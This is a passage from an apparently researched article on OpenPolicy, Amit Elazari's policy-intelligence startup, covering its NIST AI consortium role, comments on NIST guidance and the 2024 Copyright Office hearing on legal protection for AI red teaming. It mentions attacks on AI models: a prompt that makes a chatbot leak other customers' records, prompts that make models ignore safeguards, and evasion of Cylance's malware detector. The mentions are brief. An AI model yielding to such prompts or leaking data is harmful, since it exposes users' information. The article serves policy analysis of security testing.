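# Amit Elazari's OpenPolicy and its role in US AI and cybersecurity policy

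## Amit Elazari and the founding of OpenPolicy

OpenPolicy is a US company that sells software for tracking laws and regulations and organizes technology companies to help shape them. Amit Elazari, a legal scholar who had run cybersecurity policy at the chipmaker Intel, founded it in 2023 with David Uzan, a software engineer. Customers get a ranked feed of policy developments that affect their business and an AI assistant that recommends how to respond, according to *OpenPolicy Products & Solutions for Government*, a product page from the reseller Carahsoft. Many customers sell cybersecurity or AI products.

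OpenPolicy matters for AI policy because much of US policy on AI safety consists of technical guidance that federal agencies write with outside advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of this guidance. Its standards are mostly voluntary, but many companies and government buyers follow them. OpenPolicy has filed comments with NIST and brought a group of AI security vendors into the consortium that advises the agency on AI. Studying the company can therefore help show whose expertise and commercial interests reach this guidance.

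### How outsiders shape US technology rules

An agency planning a rule or a guidance document often begins with a request for information (RFI), a public call for written comments. It may later publish a draft and take comments on that too. For a binding regulation, the agency generally has to consider the significant comments and explain its final choices. It has more discretion when the guidance is voluntary. Agencies also set up advisory consortia, whose members give technical help over months or years. Trade associations file comments on behalf of whole industries.

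Companies also lobby legislators and officials directly, and here the difference in resources is easy to see. Fortune (2023) reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, 5% more than the year before. Intel, where Elazari then worked, raised its lobbying spending by 72%, though that figure covers the whole company, not just cybersecurity.

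In August 2023, Geiger and Elazari (2023) offered a four-hour workshop at the hacker conference DEF CON, *How hackers can send feedback directly to policymakers like the pros*, on finding open consultations on regulations.gov and submitting comments from the room. Its premise was that the formal channels are open to everyone but few people outside the policy profession know how to use them. The workshop also covered what to do after commenting, such as finding the right officials to follow up with.

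Small companies usually have no employee whose job is to notice a consultation, read the draft and know what an agency can use. In an interview with the technology video channel theCUBE (2025), Elazari estimated that about 500 people do this work on cybersecurity and AI for big technology companies. She gave no source for the number. A year later, on The Defender's Log podcast episode *Attackers Move at AI Speed. Can Policy Keep Up?*, she said that people overestimate how large or well connected a company must be to have influence, and that the harder part is writing comments that can translate into policy. If she is right, the barrier is mostly the cost of the kind of expertise that OpenPolicy sells.

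### Bug bounties and Disclose.io

Elazari practiced technology, venture capital and merger law at one of Israel's largest firms and then earned a doctorate in law at Berkeley. There she researched bug bounties, programs in which an organization pays outside hackers for the security flaws they find in its systems. The AI field has a related practice, red teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that its developers can fix the flaws.

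Elazari (2018) argued in *Private Ordering Shaping Cybersecurity Policy* that bug bounty programs often did not legally protect the hackers they invited. US anti-hacking laws are broad and unclear enough to threaten well-meant testing, so hackers depend on permission. The company or the bounty platform sets the terms of that permission in a contract it drafts alone, which the hacker can only accept or reject. Many of these contracts shifted the risk of lawsuits and prosecution onto the hacker instead of authorizing access. The contracts in effect served as regulation while legislators and courts struggled with the problem, and Elazari still counted them as progress because they invited more than 120,000 hackers to sell their findings legally.

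Elazari's remedy was a standard safe harbor, a promise in law or in a contract not to sue or prosecute people who test a system in good faith. Her #legalbugbounty project took Creative Commons and open-source licenses as its model. Hackers would learn one text instead of a new one for every program, companies would save on drafting, and a company that refused the standard wording would stand out. In a 2017 article for the security company Tripwire, she also called on hackers to unite and negotiate better terms.

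In August 2018 Elazari and Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties for others, launched Disclose.io, a free set of such terms. It drew on her project, on an earlier framework by Bugcrowd and CipherLaw, and on work at Dropbox. Bugcrowd (2018) counted around 18 companies whose programs already used suitable language.

The core of Disclose.io is a short clause, *Safe Harbor*, that an organization can add to its existing policy. The organization declares that research under the policy is authorized under anti-hacking law and promises not to start or support legal action over accidental, good-faith violations. It also waives claims under laws against bypassing technical locks (Section 1201 in US copyright law) and any of its own terms of service that would interfere with testing. Researchers, in The Next Web's summary, promise to respect the program's scope and disclosure rules and to access only the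 data they need to demonstrate the flaw. The protection is limited because an organization can waive only its own claims. If a test strays onto a cloud provider's servers, the provider can still sue, and the organization promises only to make it known that the researcher followed the policy.

Bugcrowd made the safe harbor the default for new programs on its platform and later reported that almost all new customers kept it. Bugcrowd's founder, Casey Ellis, told PortSwigger that Disclose.io was a stopgap until the law protected researchers. Under the Trump administration, the Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *A Court Ruling on Bug Bounties Just Made the Internet Less Safe* still called for a statutory safe harbor.

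*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, an analysis of how companies and hackers behave in bug bounties, found that a legal safe harbor can lower a company's payoff from its program. At the launch of Disclose.io, Elazari had said that companies usually left safe harbor language out unintentionally. If some of them do better without it, a free template will not persuade them to add it.

### From Intel to a startup

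Elazari went on to head cybersecurity policy at Intel. While there, she chaired the cybersecurity committee of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members include many of the largest technology companies. She told The Defender's Log that seeing from the inside how such companies take part in policymaking inspired OpenPolicy. Large companies, she said, belong to many groups and file comments through them, and government prefers to deal with coalitions. She had drawn the same lesson from organizing hackers around Disclose.io. Unlike those hackers, who shared a legal risk, OpenPolicy's members are businesses, some of them competitors, and many are paying customers.

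Dated sources place OpenPolicy's founding in the spring of 2023. RSA Conference's *Dr. Amit Elazari*, a speaker page for a talk on April 24, 2023, lists her at both Intel and "Open Policy". At the same conference in May 2024, she told theCUBE (2024) that she had announced her vision there a year earlier, while finishing her job at Intel. In 2025 she dated the idea to around May 2023, slightly too late to fit the speaker page. By August 11, 2023, the DEF CON program listed her as OpenPolicy's co-founder and chief executive. One company directory page, Populer's *OpenPolicy*, gives the founding year as 2026, which cannot be right. None of these sources gives a date of incorporation.

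Elazari co-founded OpenPolicy with David Uzan, whom she named as her co-founder in both of her interviews with theCUBE. The company's standard description, which the AI safety company Alice (2025) included in a partnership announcement, says Elazari founded OpenPolicy and mentions no one else. The Org's *David Uzan* lists him as chief technology officer, based in Tel Aviv, with degrees in economics and computer science, and says he previously led technology at the fitness company Blazepod.

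Much less is public about OpenPolicy's funding. The same company text refers to "leading venture firms" as backers, and in 2025 Elazari mentioned "angels and investors", but neither names them. The amounts they invested and the shares they own are also undisclosed. This matters somewhat more than it would for most startups, because an investor with other holdings in security or AI companies could gain from the rules OpenPolicy comments on.

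It is also unclear whether Intel invested in OpenPolicy. Elazari called her former employer a partner in 2024, and Intel and its investment arm, Intel Capital, were among the co-hosts of an OpenPolicy party at that year's conference, but neither fact shows that Intel invested. TheCUBE was another co-host, and in 2025 its interviewer John Furrier told Elazari on air that he was biased in OpenPolicy's favor. The channel's interviews show how she explains the company, but they are weak evidence that her explanation is correct.

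### The case for policy intelligence

Elazari (2023) set out the business reasoning in *Policy Intelligence* on September 29, 2023, a month before President Biden's executive order on AI. Cybersecurity startups, often founded by veterans of the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200, have excellent engineers and investors, she wrote, but still struggle to work out which product the market is missing. Future regulations and standards often create demand for such a product, because customers buy security products largely to comply. A startup that sees a requirement coming can therefore build for a market that barely exists yet. Big technology companies have policy staff to anticipate requirements, but most startups and venture investors do not.

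Her clearest example, from the 2024 interview, was about governments that want data to stay within their borders. She said the big cloud providers had policy staff who saw these requirements coming, which gave the companies enough time to design "sovereign cloud" services that met them.

The mechanism is plausible, but her evidence for the size of its effect is weak. The article cites only unnamed market intelligence firms for the claim about compliance and buying decisions. In 2025 she said that policy makes up about half of the buyer's problem, and in 2026 she said that legal and policy risk heavily affects 50% to 80% of a regulated organization's technology stack. She gave no source for either figure.

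The article also makes a public-interest argument that governments hear from only a few companies, which leads to outdated regulation that misses what innovators know. Generative AI could make policy easier to follow and let many more companies respond, which would improve the rules. In 2025 Elazari made both the commercial and the public argument, saying that OpenPolicy connects policy to revenue for its customers and also helps democracy.

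Informing government often also serves vendors' interests. A company that builds defenses for AI models probably knows things about attacks on them that a standards agency does not, and sharing this knowledge in a comment may enlarge the company's market. The two goals conflict when the best rule is not the one that sells the most products. For example, if an agency asks how to protect AI systems from a certain attack, and a free change of settings works about as well as a commercial tool, a coalition of vendors has little reason to say so. Elazari told theCUBE in 2024 that engagement creates market opportunities, because government comes to understand the need for "those security solutions in the requirements".

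OpenPolicy's promise to spread foresight is also in tension with selling it, because early knowledge is worth most when competitors lack it. If OpenPolicy gave every company the same view of future regulation, they could all plan better, but much of the competitive advantage would disappear.

The outsiders in the article are companies, startups and investors. It does not mention consumers, public-interest groups or the people whom AI systems affect, so the "democratizing" that OpenPolicy promises mainly widens access among businesses. Even among businesses, access was limited at first. Elazari said in 2024 that the youngest startups were often too early to become customers, although OpenPolicy advised some of them anyway.

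None of this makes the public claim false. Nearly everyone who comments on a draft rule has some interest in it, officials know this, and a small vendor's self-interested comment can correct a large company's. Elazari also did not simply argue for more regulation. She warned that strict requirements could drive innovators to other countries. That worry only partly matches the interests of her customers, young security vendors that bear the cost of new rules but also profit from them by selling compliance and security products.

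## OpenPolicy in White House and NIST work on AI safety

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it assigned NIST to write guidance on the risks of generative AI and on AI red teaming. The same day, OpenPolicy and eight technology companies issued a joint statement welcoming the order. The companies were Armis, Astrix Security, Axonius, Cranium AI, Cybeats, HiddenLayer, Kiteworks and Protect AI. Cranium AI, HiddenLayer and Protect AI sold security for AI systems. The statement's heading called all eight AI security companies, though Armis and Axonius mainly sold tools for tracking the devices on a company's network, and Kiteworks sold secure file sharing.

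The White House (2023) reprinted the statement a day later on a page of praise for the order, alongside remarks from Microsoft, Alphabet and the US Chamber of Commerce. The signatories called the order a "sound framework" for dealing with AI threats. They added that supporting trusted AI means supporting the development of products that defend against those threats. They did not mention NIST or commit to any action.

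Three months later, in a comment to NIST, OpenPolicy (2024) wrote that its "commitment to work with NIST is documented" on that White House page. The page contains no such commitment. The error is small, since OpenPolicy later worked with NIST, but the comment presents an endorsement as a working relationship. The White House was collecting praise for the president's order, and OpenPolicy's appearance on the page does not show that officials had asked it for advice.

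### The NIST AI consortium

OpenPolicy took on a more substantial role in February 2024, when the Commerce Department launched the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC). The consortium brought together more than 200 organizations to help NIST's AI Safety Institute develop the science of testing AI systems and making them safe. NIST listed OpenPolicy among the first members, along with large AI developers, banks, universities and civil society groups. Of the eight companies that had signed the joint statement, only Cranium AI was on the list.

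On February 8, 2024, HiddenLayer (2024) announced that it was joining the consortium's work "via the OpenPolicy AI Coalition". Lasso Security, a Tel Aviv startup that protects large language models, published a nearly identical announcement. NIST listed neither company. Lasso explained that the whole coalition would count as one of the roughly 200 participants.

This arrangement let small companies share one membership and the work that came with it. Some also had direct access to NIST. Cranium AI was a member in its own name, and HiddenLayer, which had raised $50 million the previous September, presented at a NIST workshop in January 2024 and sent the agency its own written comments. The coalition probably mattered more to startups with no policy staff.

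In both announcements Elazari promised that the coalition would provide "research, frameworks, benchmarks, policy support, and tooling". The policy support is easy to find. OpenPolicy sent NIST two long comments, and in April 2024 it sent one to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, on how the government should buy AI (OpenPolicy, 2024). The other contributions are hard to trace. NIST's membership lists contain only names, and in the acknowledgments of its main guidance on generative AI, NIST thanks a public working group and individual researchers but no consortium member by name. Elazari's promise is not evidence that the coalition gave NIST benchmarks or tools, though it may have done so without these records showing it.

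The consortium continued after President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Trump issued his own AI order three days later, and his administration then asked the public, through the Federal Register (2025), to suggest actions for a new AI plan. In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CIO Dive reported in January 2026 that CAISI was asking for ways to secure AI agents, which are systems that can take actions on their own.

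The consortium is now called the NIST AI Consortium. Its membership list, as updated by NIST on October 20, 2026, still includes "OpenPolicy, Inc." but no longer includes Cranium AI. HiddenLayer and Lasso are also absent, but they never had their own entries, so they may or may not still take part through OpenPolicy. The list does not show how active OpenPolicy is.

### The February 2024 comment

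In December 2023, NIST published a request for information (Federal Register, 2023) asking for help with several of its tasks under the order, including safety guidelines and work on international standards. OpenPolicy replied on February 2, 2024, in a ten-page letter signed by Elazari, which cited the White House page.

OpenPolicy mainly argued that publishing more security controls for AI (the measures a standard sets out for organizations to apply) would achieve little unless NIST also found a way to get organizations to adopt them. It wrote that governance based on documents alone had already proved insufficient. It wanted software to check continually what risks an AI system faces and whether the controls are working, including while people are using the system. It also wanted NIST to publish controls in formats that software can read, such as OSCAL, so that organizations could match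 new requirements to the ones they already follow.

Suppose a company reviews its customer-service chatbot in March and files the paperwork. In June an attacker finds a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal other customers' records. The paperwork wouldn't show the leak, but a monitor that examines the chatbot's inputs and outputs might catch it.

OpenPolicy also asked NIST to align its AI guidance with existing cybersecurity rules. The government was preparing a form for its software suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices. The form relied on a NIST framework that the AI order was expected to change. NIST was separately revising its security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive government information. OpenPolicy warned that if AI rules developed separately from these efforts, agencies would end up with separate budgets, audits and risk frameworks for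 overlapping problems. This is sensible advice for anyone who has to comply. It could also enlarge the market for AI security, because NIST guidance becomes hard to avoid once a government contract refers to it.

For red teaming, OpenPolicy recommended combining automated tools with human testers, some looking for any kind of flaw and others specializing in problems such as deepfakes. It also wanted separate methods for testing security and testing for other harms, such as discrimination. This recommendation drew on a comment by the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that advocates better legal conditions for security research. OpenPolicy also encouraged "bias bounties", which extend bug bounties to unfair behavior by AI systems.

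Elazari's earlier work is most visible in the passage on safe harbors. OpenPolicy wrote that if NIST recommended bounties and outside testing, it should also support better protection for the testers in contracts and legislation. It referred NIST to its filing in the Copyright Office's Section 1201 case, where it was arguing for legal protection of AI testing. This recommendation has less to do with selling products than most of the others. It would help independent researchers, including those who find flaws in the products of OpenPolicy's own members.

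In another passage, OpenPolicy called for disclosure of autonomous AI agents and for controls on how they interact with software and people, almost two years before CAISI's consultation on agents. But OpenPolicy was mostly worried about malicious bots that scrape data or manipulate social media trends, whereas CAISI asked how to build and deploy agents securely.

### Technical advice from companies that sell the tools

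OpenPolicy illustrated its letter with three diagrams, each credited to a company that sells AI security, so a NIST official could see that vendors had contributed. Lasso's diagram showed the security lifecycle of a language model, HiddenLayer's showed a method for securing AI models, and Cranium AI's showed a way to measure model risk for compliance. OpenPolicy did not say in the letter whether any of these vendors paid it. It described innovative companies as communities that it "collaborates with", while Elazari called them "the communities we represent" in the consortium announcements six days later.

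OpenPolicy's advice to NIST could come close to a sales pitch. It recommended "non-invasive, software-based measures" for protecting models. In its own response to NIST, dated a day earlier, HiddenLayer (2024) described its main product as a "noninvasive, software-based approach" to monitoring what goes into and comes out of AI models. HiddenLayer also asked NIST to write requirements for purpose-built run-time protection tools into its standards, which would have made using such products an official expectation.

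HiddenLayer cited a real incident from 2019, in which attackers learned enough about the security company Cylance's AI malware detector to evade it. HiddenLayer's founders, who worked at Cylance at the time, handled the response. HiddenLayer wrote that Cylance had a strong security team and met several recognized compliance standards, but that none of its controls stopped the attack. The incident supports OpenPolicy's view that documented compliance is not enough. It is much weaker evidence for buying a run-time monitor, because it does not show that one would have stopped the attack.

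Neither letter fills that gap, because OpenPolicy gave no figures on how many attacks run-time monitoring catches, how often it raises false alarms or what it costs. Although NIST had good reason to take the problem seriously, it had less reason to accept the vendors' account of the solution. In the chatbot example, the company might do better by denying the chatbot access to other customers' records. OpenPolicy did recommend access controls and data classification, which an organization can often set up without a specialist AI vendor, but it didn't explain how to decide when these would be enough.

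### Rewording NIST AI 600-1

Readers can compare the proposals in a second OpenPolicy comment word by word with what NIST published. In April 2024 NIST released a draft of AI 600-1, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, and in the Federal Register (2024) it set a June 2 deadline for comments on this and three other drafts. AI 600-1 applies NIST's earlier AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. It consists largely of suggested actions for organizations, with more than 400 in the draft.

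The comment from OpenPolicy (2024), dated June 2, begins with general advice that repeats much of the February letter. It then goes through MEASURE 2.7, the part of the draft on the security and resilience of AI systems. OpenPolicy offered new wording for ten of the 25 actions listed there. It also wanted to widen the heading to include qualities such as privacy, equity and effectiveness.

NIST published the final version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in July. It left the heading unchanged and cut MEASURE 2.7 to nine actions. The table shows what happened to OpenPolicy's ten edits; "dropped" means the action is missing from the final MEASURE 2.7.

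| Draft action | OpenPolicy's proposed change | Result in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| 001: assess security threats | Add autonomous agents, model theft, AI inference, bypass and extraction | All five terms appear |
| 003: compare security with industry standards | Add functionality, safety, transparency and trustworthiness | Kept without the additions |
| 005: exchange findings with security experts | Add examples such as data analysis and model training | Dropped |
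| 007: choose security metrics | Add inference, bypass and extraction | All three terms appear |
| 009: measure how reliably content can be verified | Add access controls, compliance auditing and model integrity verification | Two appear; "conformity assessment" stands in place of "compliance auditing" |
| 010: measure response times to incidents | Refer to real-time response | Dropped |
| 011: track whether security advice is followed | Add confidentiality of sensitive information and communications | Shortened, without the additions |
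| 015: count incident reports from users | Add reports from industry databases | Dropped |
| 016: perform AI red teaming | Add generalist and specialist testers, misinformation and deepfakes | Kept without the additions |
| 019: track access to training data | Add monitoring | Dropped |

Three of the ten edits closely match the final text, most clearly the edit to Action 007. The draft suggested metrics such as the number of unauthorized access attempts, penetrations and provenance verification (checking where content came from). OpenPolicy inserted "inference, bypass, extraction" after the access attempts, and NIST's final sentence is identical to OpenPolicy's version.

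The insertion is also awkward because inference, bypass and extraction are kinds of attack, not metrics. In an inference attack, someone studies a model's answers to learn about the model or its training data. A bypass gets harmful input past a model that should have caught it, and extraction copies the model or pulls data out of it. An editor working alone might well have added these attacks somewhere in the document, but would be unlikely to put the same three, in the same order, into a list where they do not quite fit.

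The final text of action 001 lists "model theft", "AI inference", "bypass" and "extraction" in OpenPolicy's order, with a reference to the exposure of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) inserted after "model theft". It also includes "autonomous agents", slightly later in the list than OpenPolicy had put it. None of these five terms was in the draft action as quoted by the security company Socket.

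### Where the words came from

Matching wording does not prove that NIST took it from OpenPolicy. OpenPolicy is not on NIST's published list of about 80 comments on the draft. Its letter is addressed to the consultation's mailbox and dated the day of the deadline. Late arrival alone would not explain the omission, because the list includes a late comment, received on June 26. NIST may have left the letter off by mistake or never received it.

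HiddenLayer, which is on the list with a comment received on June 2, is the most likely alternative source. Slides from its talk at the January workshop, published by NIST (2024), already included "inference" and "bypass" among the most common types of attack on AI. HiddenLayer could have sent NIST the same edits, or written them for OpenPolicy to send. Several other companies and groups on the list also work on security, and one of them could have proposed the words.

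"Autonomous agents" was a theme of OpenPolicy's February letter, while HiddenLayer's letter from the same week did not mention agents. The edits to action 009, on access controls and model integrity, also go beyond the attack types on HiddenLayer's slides. This suggests that the wording came either from OpenPolicy's letter or from a text that OpenPolicy and HiddenLayer shared. Someone in the coalition's circle very likely supplied the wording, but it is less certain that OpenPolicy got it to NIST.

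HiddenLayer also used the final guidance for marketing, presenting its products in a post as a way to follow NIST's recommendations. The new wording could help sell them, since a customer who reads that it should assess "AI inference, bypass, extraction" may look for a company that sells protection against those attacks.

The change to NIST's advice was still modest. In the draft, NIST had already advised organizations to red-team their systems against several related attacks, including membership inference (working out whether particular data was used in training) and model extraction. OpenPolicy's terms added similar concerns to the more general actions on threats and metrics. These terms describe real attacks, and assessing them probably makes an organization somewhat safer.

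NIST did not adopt the edits closest to particular products. For action 011, OpenPolicy proposed adding "sensitive content communications", a phrase that Kiteworks used to market its file-sharing products. The phrase does not appear in the final action. Elsewhere in the letter, OpenPolicy asked NIST to address secure file-sharing technology, which is useful but hardly specific to generative AI.

OpenPolicy's larger request, for automated checks at run time, is not in MEASURE 2.7 either. None of its nine final actions calls for them, and NIST dropped a draft action on monitoring deployed systems for unusual use and security risks. A neighboring part of the guide suggests verifying that a system can monitor its outputs and recover when it detects a security problem, but organizations can choose how to do this, including with tools they build themselves.

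## The 2024 Copyright Office case on legal protection for AI testing

When OpenPolicy asked NIST to support safe harbors for AI testers in February 2024, it was already seeking one from the US Copyright Office. The Office reviews exemptions to Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which generally forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Bypassing a lock can be illegal even if the person copies nothing.

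According to the Library of Congress's 2024 rule, Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law and left others to a review every three years. Anyone who wants a new exemption can petition the Copyright Office, which then takes evidence from supporters and opponents. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) and makes a recommendation to the Librarian of Congress, who issues the final rule. Supporters have to show that the ban is hurting lawful uses of copyrighted works, or probably will within three years, and not just that a use is valuable.

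The existing exemption for good-faith security research protected someone looking for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it was much less clear that it protected someone checking whether an AI system discriminates. In 2023 AI researchers petitioned for a new exemption, and that October the U.S. Copyright Office (2023) invited comments on it as Proposed Class 4.

Most of the research at issue involved using an AI system's normal interface to try to get biased, false or harmful output. A company that notices this may suspend the researcher's account. Researchers feared that getting around a suspension, a usage limit or a model's safeguards would count as bypassing a technical lock.

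### Elazari's arguments

The Office held a two-hour online hearing on April 17, 2024. Elazari spoke for the exemption, along with representatives of the bug bounty company HackerOne, MIT, Cranium AI and the Hacking Policy Council. The council's founder, Harley Geiger, had given the DEF CON workshop with her the summer before. In the transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Geiger makes most of the legal argument and defends wording his council had proposed. Elazari often begins by agreeing with him but also makes her own points.

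The Office had titled the class "Generative AI Research", but she wanted the exemption to cover all AI, in line with the broader definitions in Executive Order 14110 and other policies. Shayne Longpre, an MIT doctoral student who studies AI, said that facial recognition systems aren't generative, but their biases can still have serious consequences.

Elazari wanted to protect research on bias and reliability as well as security. She cited *Sandvig*, a federal case about anti-hacking law, to show how researchers test online systems for discrimination and how terms of use can forbid this. Security researchers, including many who worked on AI, already had some protection. This part of the proposal would mainly have helped people who study other harms, so it seems unlikely to have been meant as a favor to the security vendors in OpenPolicy's coalition.

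Her request to drop the word "solely" is easier to connect to commercial interests. The security exemption covers people who bypass a lock "solely" for good-faith research, and OpenPolicy had asked the Office to leave the word out of the AI exemption. In the previous round, the Office had found no evidence that the word discouraged research, so Brandy Karl, a lawyer there, asked Elazari for some. Elazari answered that money can make a researcher's motives less clear. She had once received a bounty for this kind of research, and she said that testing companies work for pay and academics for grants.

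Geiger then weakened her case by recalling that the Office had already said publishing a paper or doing research as part of a job did not break the "solely" rule. His council was satisfied with that and had kept the word in its own proposal. He later relied on the word himself. Morgan Reed, president of the trade group ACT | The App Association, asked whether a company could test a competitor's model under the exemption and then use what it collected to train its own. Geiger replied that this would probably not be "solely" for good-faith research. Elazari herself said the exemption would be worth having even with "solely" in it.

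The Office was also studying copyright and generative AI at the time, and Karl asked whether it should wait three years before ruling on research. Elazari said no. She argued that the value of testing AI was settled, even if the copyright status of AI output was not, because the White House and several agencies were already calling for testing.

She added that some laws required outside testing, citing one "in the State of New York" that requires third-party audits. She almost certainly meant New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit. The law shows that lawmakers value outside testing, but it is weak evidence that auditors need permission to bypass digital locks, because its auditors generally work with the employer's cooperation.

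Elazari, who had experience with voluntary promises by companies, told the Office that Disclose.io still lacked broad adoption even though the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others promoted it. Companies that did use such terms focused on security, so she considered it unrealistic to expect companies to protect bias research on their own. She also said that the few existing programs admitted only a small group of testers, whereas finding bias takes people from many backgrounds. Reed replied that companies had practical reasons to restrict bias bounties. He said that a security tester either gets into a system or doesn't, but whether an answer is biased can depend on the reader's culture.

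### The case against the exemption

The opponents included the organizations that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and Steven Englund, a lawyer for film, music, video game and news trade groups. Englund objected that the exemption would reach games, streaming services and almost any other software because so many products now use AI. Michael Ayers, who represented the Blu-ray licensing body, gave the example of a disc player that uses AI to sharpen the picture, and asked if a researcher would be allowed to bypass its locks to check whether it treats faces of different races differently.

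Geiger said yes and called it "a terrific example" of the research he wanted to protect. He argued that existing software exemptions were at least as broad, and that the council's wording excluded anyone who used the results to infringe copyright. His answer was reasonable about the research itself, but his enthusiasm probably did little to reassure the people who license the player's locks, because those locks also protect films.

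David Taylor, counsel for the DVD licensing body, complained that the AI researchers offered hypotheticals, while security researchers had won their exemption by bringing the Office many examples over several rounds. Longpre did give some examples. His lab had considered testing one company's AI systems and emailed the company for permission, but never heard back, which left it worried about legal liability. Some of his co-authors had lost their accounts, and money they had paid, while testing the image generator Midjourney. He also cited an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and others called for legal protection.

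Englund had searched the letter for any mention of Section 1201 or of bypassing locks and found none. He thought the signatories were worried about terms of service, the contracts that users accept when they open an account. Longpre answered that the letter did mention legal reprisals and that a community letter did not need to cite statutes. That is true, but the letter did not help the Office decide whether Section 1201 in particular was discouraging research.

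The dispute over terms of service was central to the case. A researcher who breaks a company's terms can lose their account and perhaps be sued for breach of contract. The Copyright Office has no power over either consequence, so Englund argued that if terms of service were stopping research projects, an exemption would not revive them. Geiger replied that he was not asking for immunity from contracts and that companies could still suspend accounts. He wanted to remove one legal threat that only the Copyright Office could remove.

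Both points can be right. An exemption would have reduced a researcher's legal risk, but a cautious university lawyer might still have advised against the project because of the other risks. The researchers never showed how many projects would go ahead if nothing but Section 1201 changed.

Reed questioned whether the Office was the right venue. Other agencies were working on AI testing under the executive order, and he thought researchers and companies could solve many problems by talking to each other. Longpre and Geiger said such talks could not work for thousands of researchers and a growing number of AI companies. Elazari pointed out that the Office had created the security exemption through the same process.

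The two sides also disagreed about whether the research was lawful under copyright, which an exemption requires. Neither could cite a court decision on the question. Geiger argued that the research was fair use, like the security research the Office had protected before. Englund thought the commercial interests of several speakers weighed against fair use. This gave OpenPolicy another reason to be careful about the word "solely", since an exemption that more openly allowed paid testing would have been easier to attack on this ground.

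### Small companies on both sides

Cranium AI, which had signed OpenPolicy's White House statement, supported the exemption. Its chief of AI security, Josh Harguess, told the Office that attackers can manipulate any AI model. He said some large developers forbid outsiders to red-team their models because they do it themselves, and he expected future rules to require independent testing. Such rules would benefit Cranium, which sells AI security, but his argument that a developer should not be the only one to check its own model doesn't depend on that.

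ACT, which opposed the exemption, says it represents small app developers and device makers. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple. That makes ACT's position doubtful evidence of what small companies want, especially on a question about control over software.

Although Reed was among the opponents, he called bias testing critical and said that most of his members "kind of align with the proponents". He objected to the breadth of the exemption and to the use of copyright law. A small developer could reasonably share those concerns, because it may have to pay for the computing that testers use and may struggle to tell a researcher from an attacker. Small companies that sell testing have different interests from those whose products get tested, and OpenPolicy's coalition included many security vendors. Elazari's testimony is therefore no better evidence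 of a common small-business position than Reed's.

### Was the testing illegal at all?

Kevin Li, an AI adviser at NTIA, asked the speakers whether a person violates Section 1201 by writing a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards and reveal information about itself. Taylor, an opponent of the exemption, said no. He compared it to cheating in a video game, which changes how the program behaves but does not unlock it. Ayers also doubted that it was a violation, while Englund said the record contained too little evidence to tell. Geiger, who wanted to protect such research, argued that it could well be illegal.

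The researchers could seek an exemption only if Section 1201 applied to their work. But if Taylor was right, Section 1201 didn't stop them from going ahead. Geiger saw this and said that if such prompts were legal, the Office should say so in writing.

The Justice Department had already written to the Office in support of exempting good-faith research on harmful AI outputs. It said that the security exemption covered many kinds of AI research but might not cover work on harms outside security. Englund doubted that the department had understood how broad the proposal was. He and Taylor also insisted that the Office had to reach its own view of copyright law. NTIA (2024) supported an exemption too, under the heading "AI Trustworthiness Research".

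### The refusal and what researchers gained

The Register, Shira Perlmutter, recommended against the exemption in October 2024. In her analysis, published in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she accepted that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better suited to address it. In a passage quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she attributed the harm to "third-party control of online platforms" rather than to Section 1201. The Librarian adopted all of her recommendations, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), and the rule took effect on October 28.

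This was essentially Englund's argument about terms of service. Elazari spent much of her time on the value of testing, which hardly anyone at the hearing disputed. Her points about bias, the executive order and diverse testers were sound as policy, but they did not show that Section 1201 was what kept researchers from working. Longpre came closest to showing this, but his examples also involved suspended accounts and terms of service.

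The researchers got part of what they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's clarification that some common ways of testing AI do not violate Section 1201. For those methods, the clarification may be nearly as useful as an exemption. It resulted from the question that Li had raised and Geiger had pressed, which Elazari had not taken up at the hearing.

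Despite the clarification, a court could read the law differently, and companies can still close accounts or sue for breach of contract. Other anti-hacking laws remain in force. Voluntary promises such as Disclose.io's can remove much of this risk, so the refusal left researchers more dependent on them. However, Elazari had told the Office that such promises were too rare.

### The 2027 round

The Copyright Office opened its next review in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists the exemption for good-faith security research. The Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again. Security researchers, including those who work on AI, will therefore probably keep their protection until October 2030.

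It is less clear whether anyone has asked again for an exemption covering bias and reliability. The Office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the contested medical one, into ten classes. Its overview page, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026), names only a class on software repair and does not mention OpenPolicy. Petitions were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office warned that it might not accept late ones without good cause. If nobody asked by then, researchers will probably have to wait for the following round. If somebody did, OpenPolicy can still take part, since supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit first comments and until March 22, 2027 to reply to opponents.

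## How OpenPolicy describes and sells its model, 2024 to 2026

OpenPolicy offers its customers more than comments and testimony. In May 2024, the week it launched its software, Elazari mostly talked about bringing people together. She told theCUBE (2024) that OpenPolicy tried "to create connections" that would otherwise never happen, and gave the example of the company's conference party, where officials had mixed with venture capitalists and startup founders. SiliconANGLE's *How one AI-powered platform is leveling the playing field for government policy* (2024), based on the interview, presented the company as a challenge to traditional lobbying.

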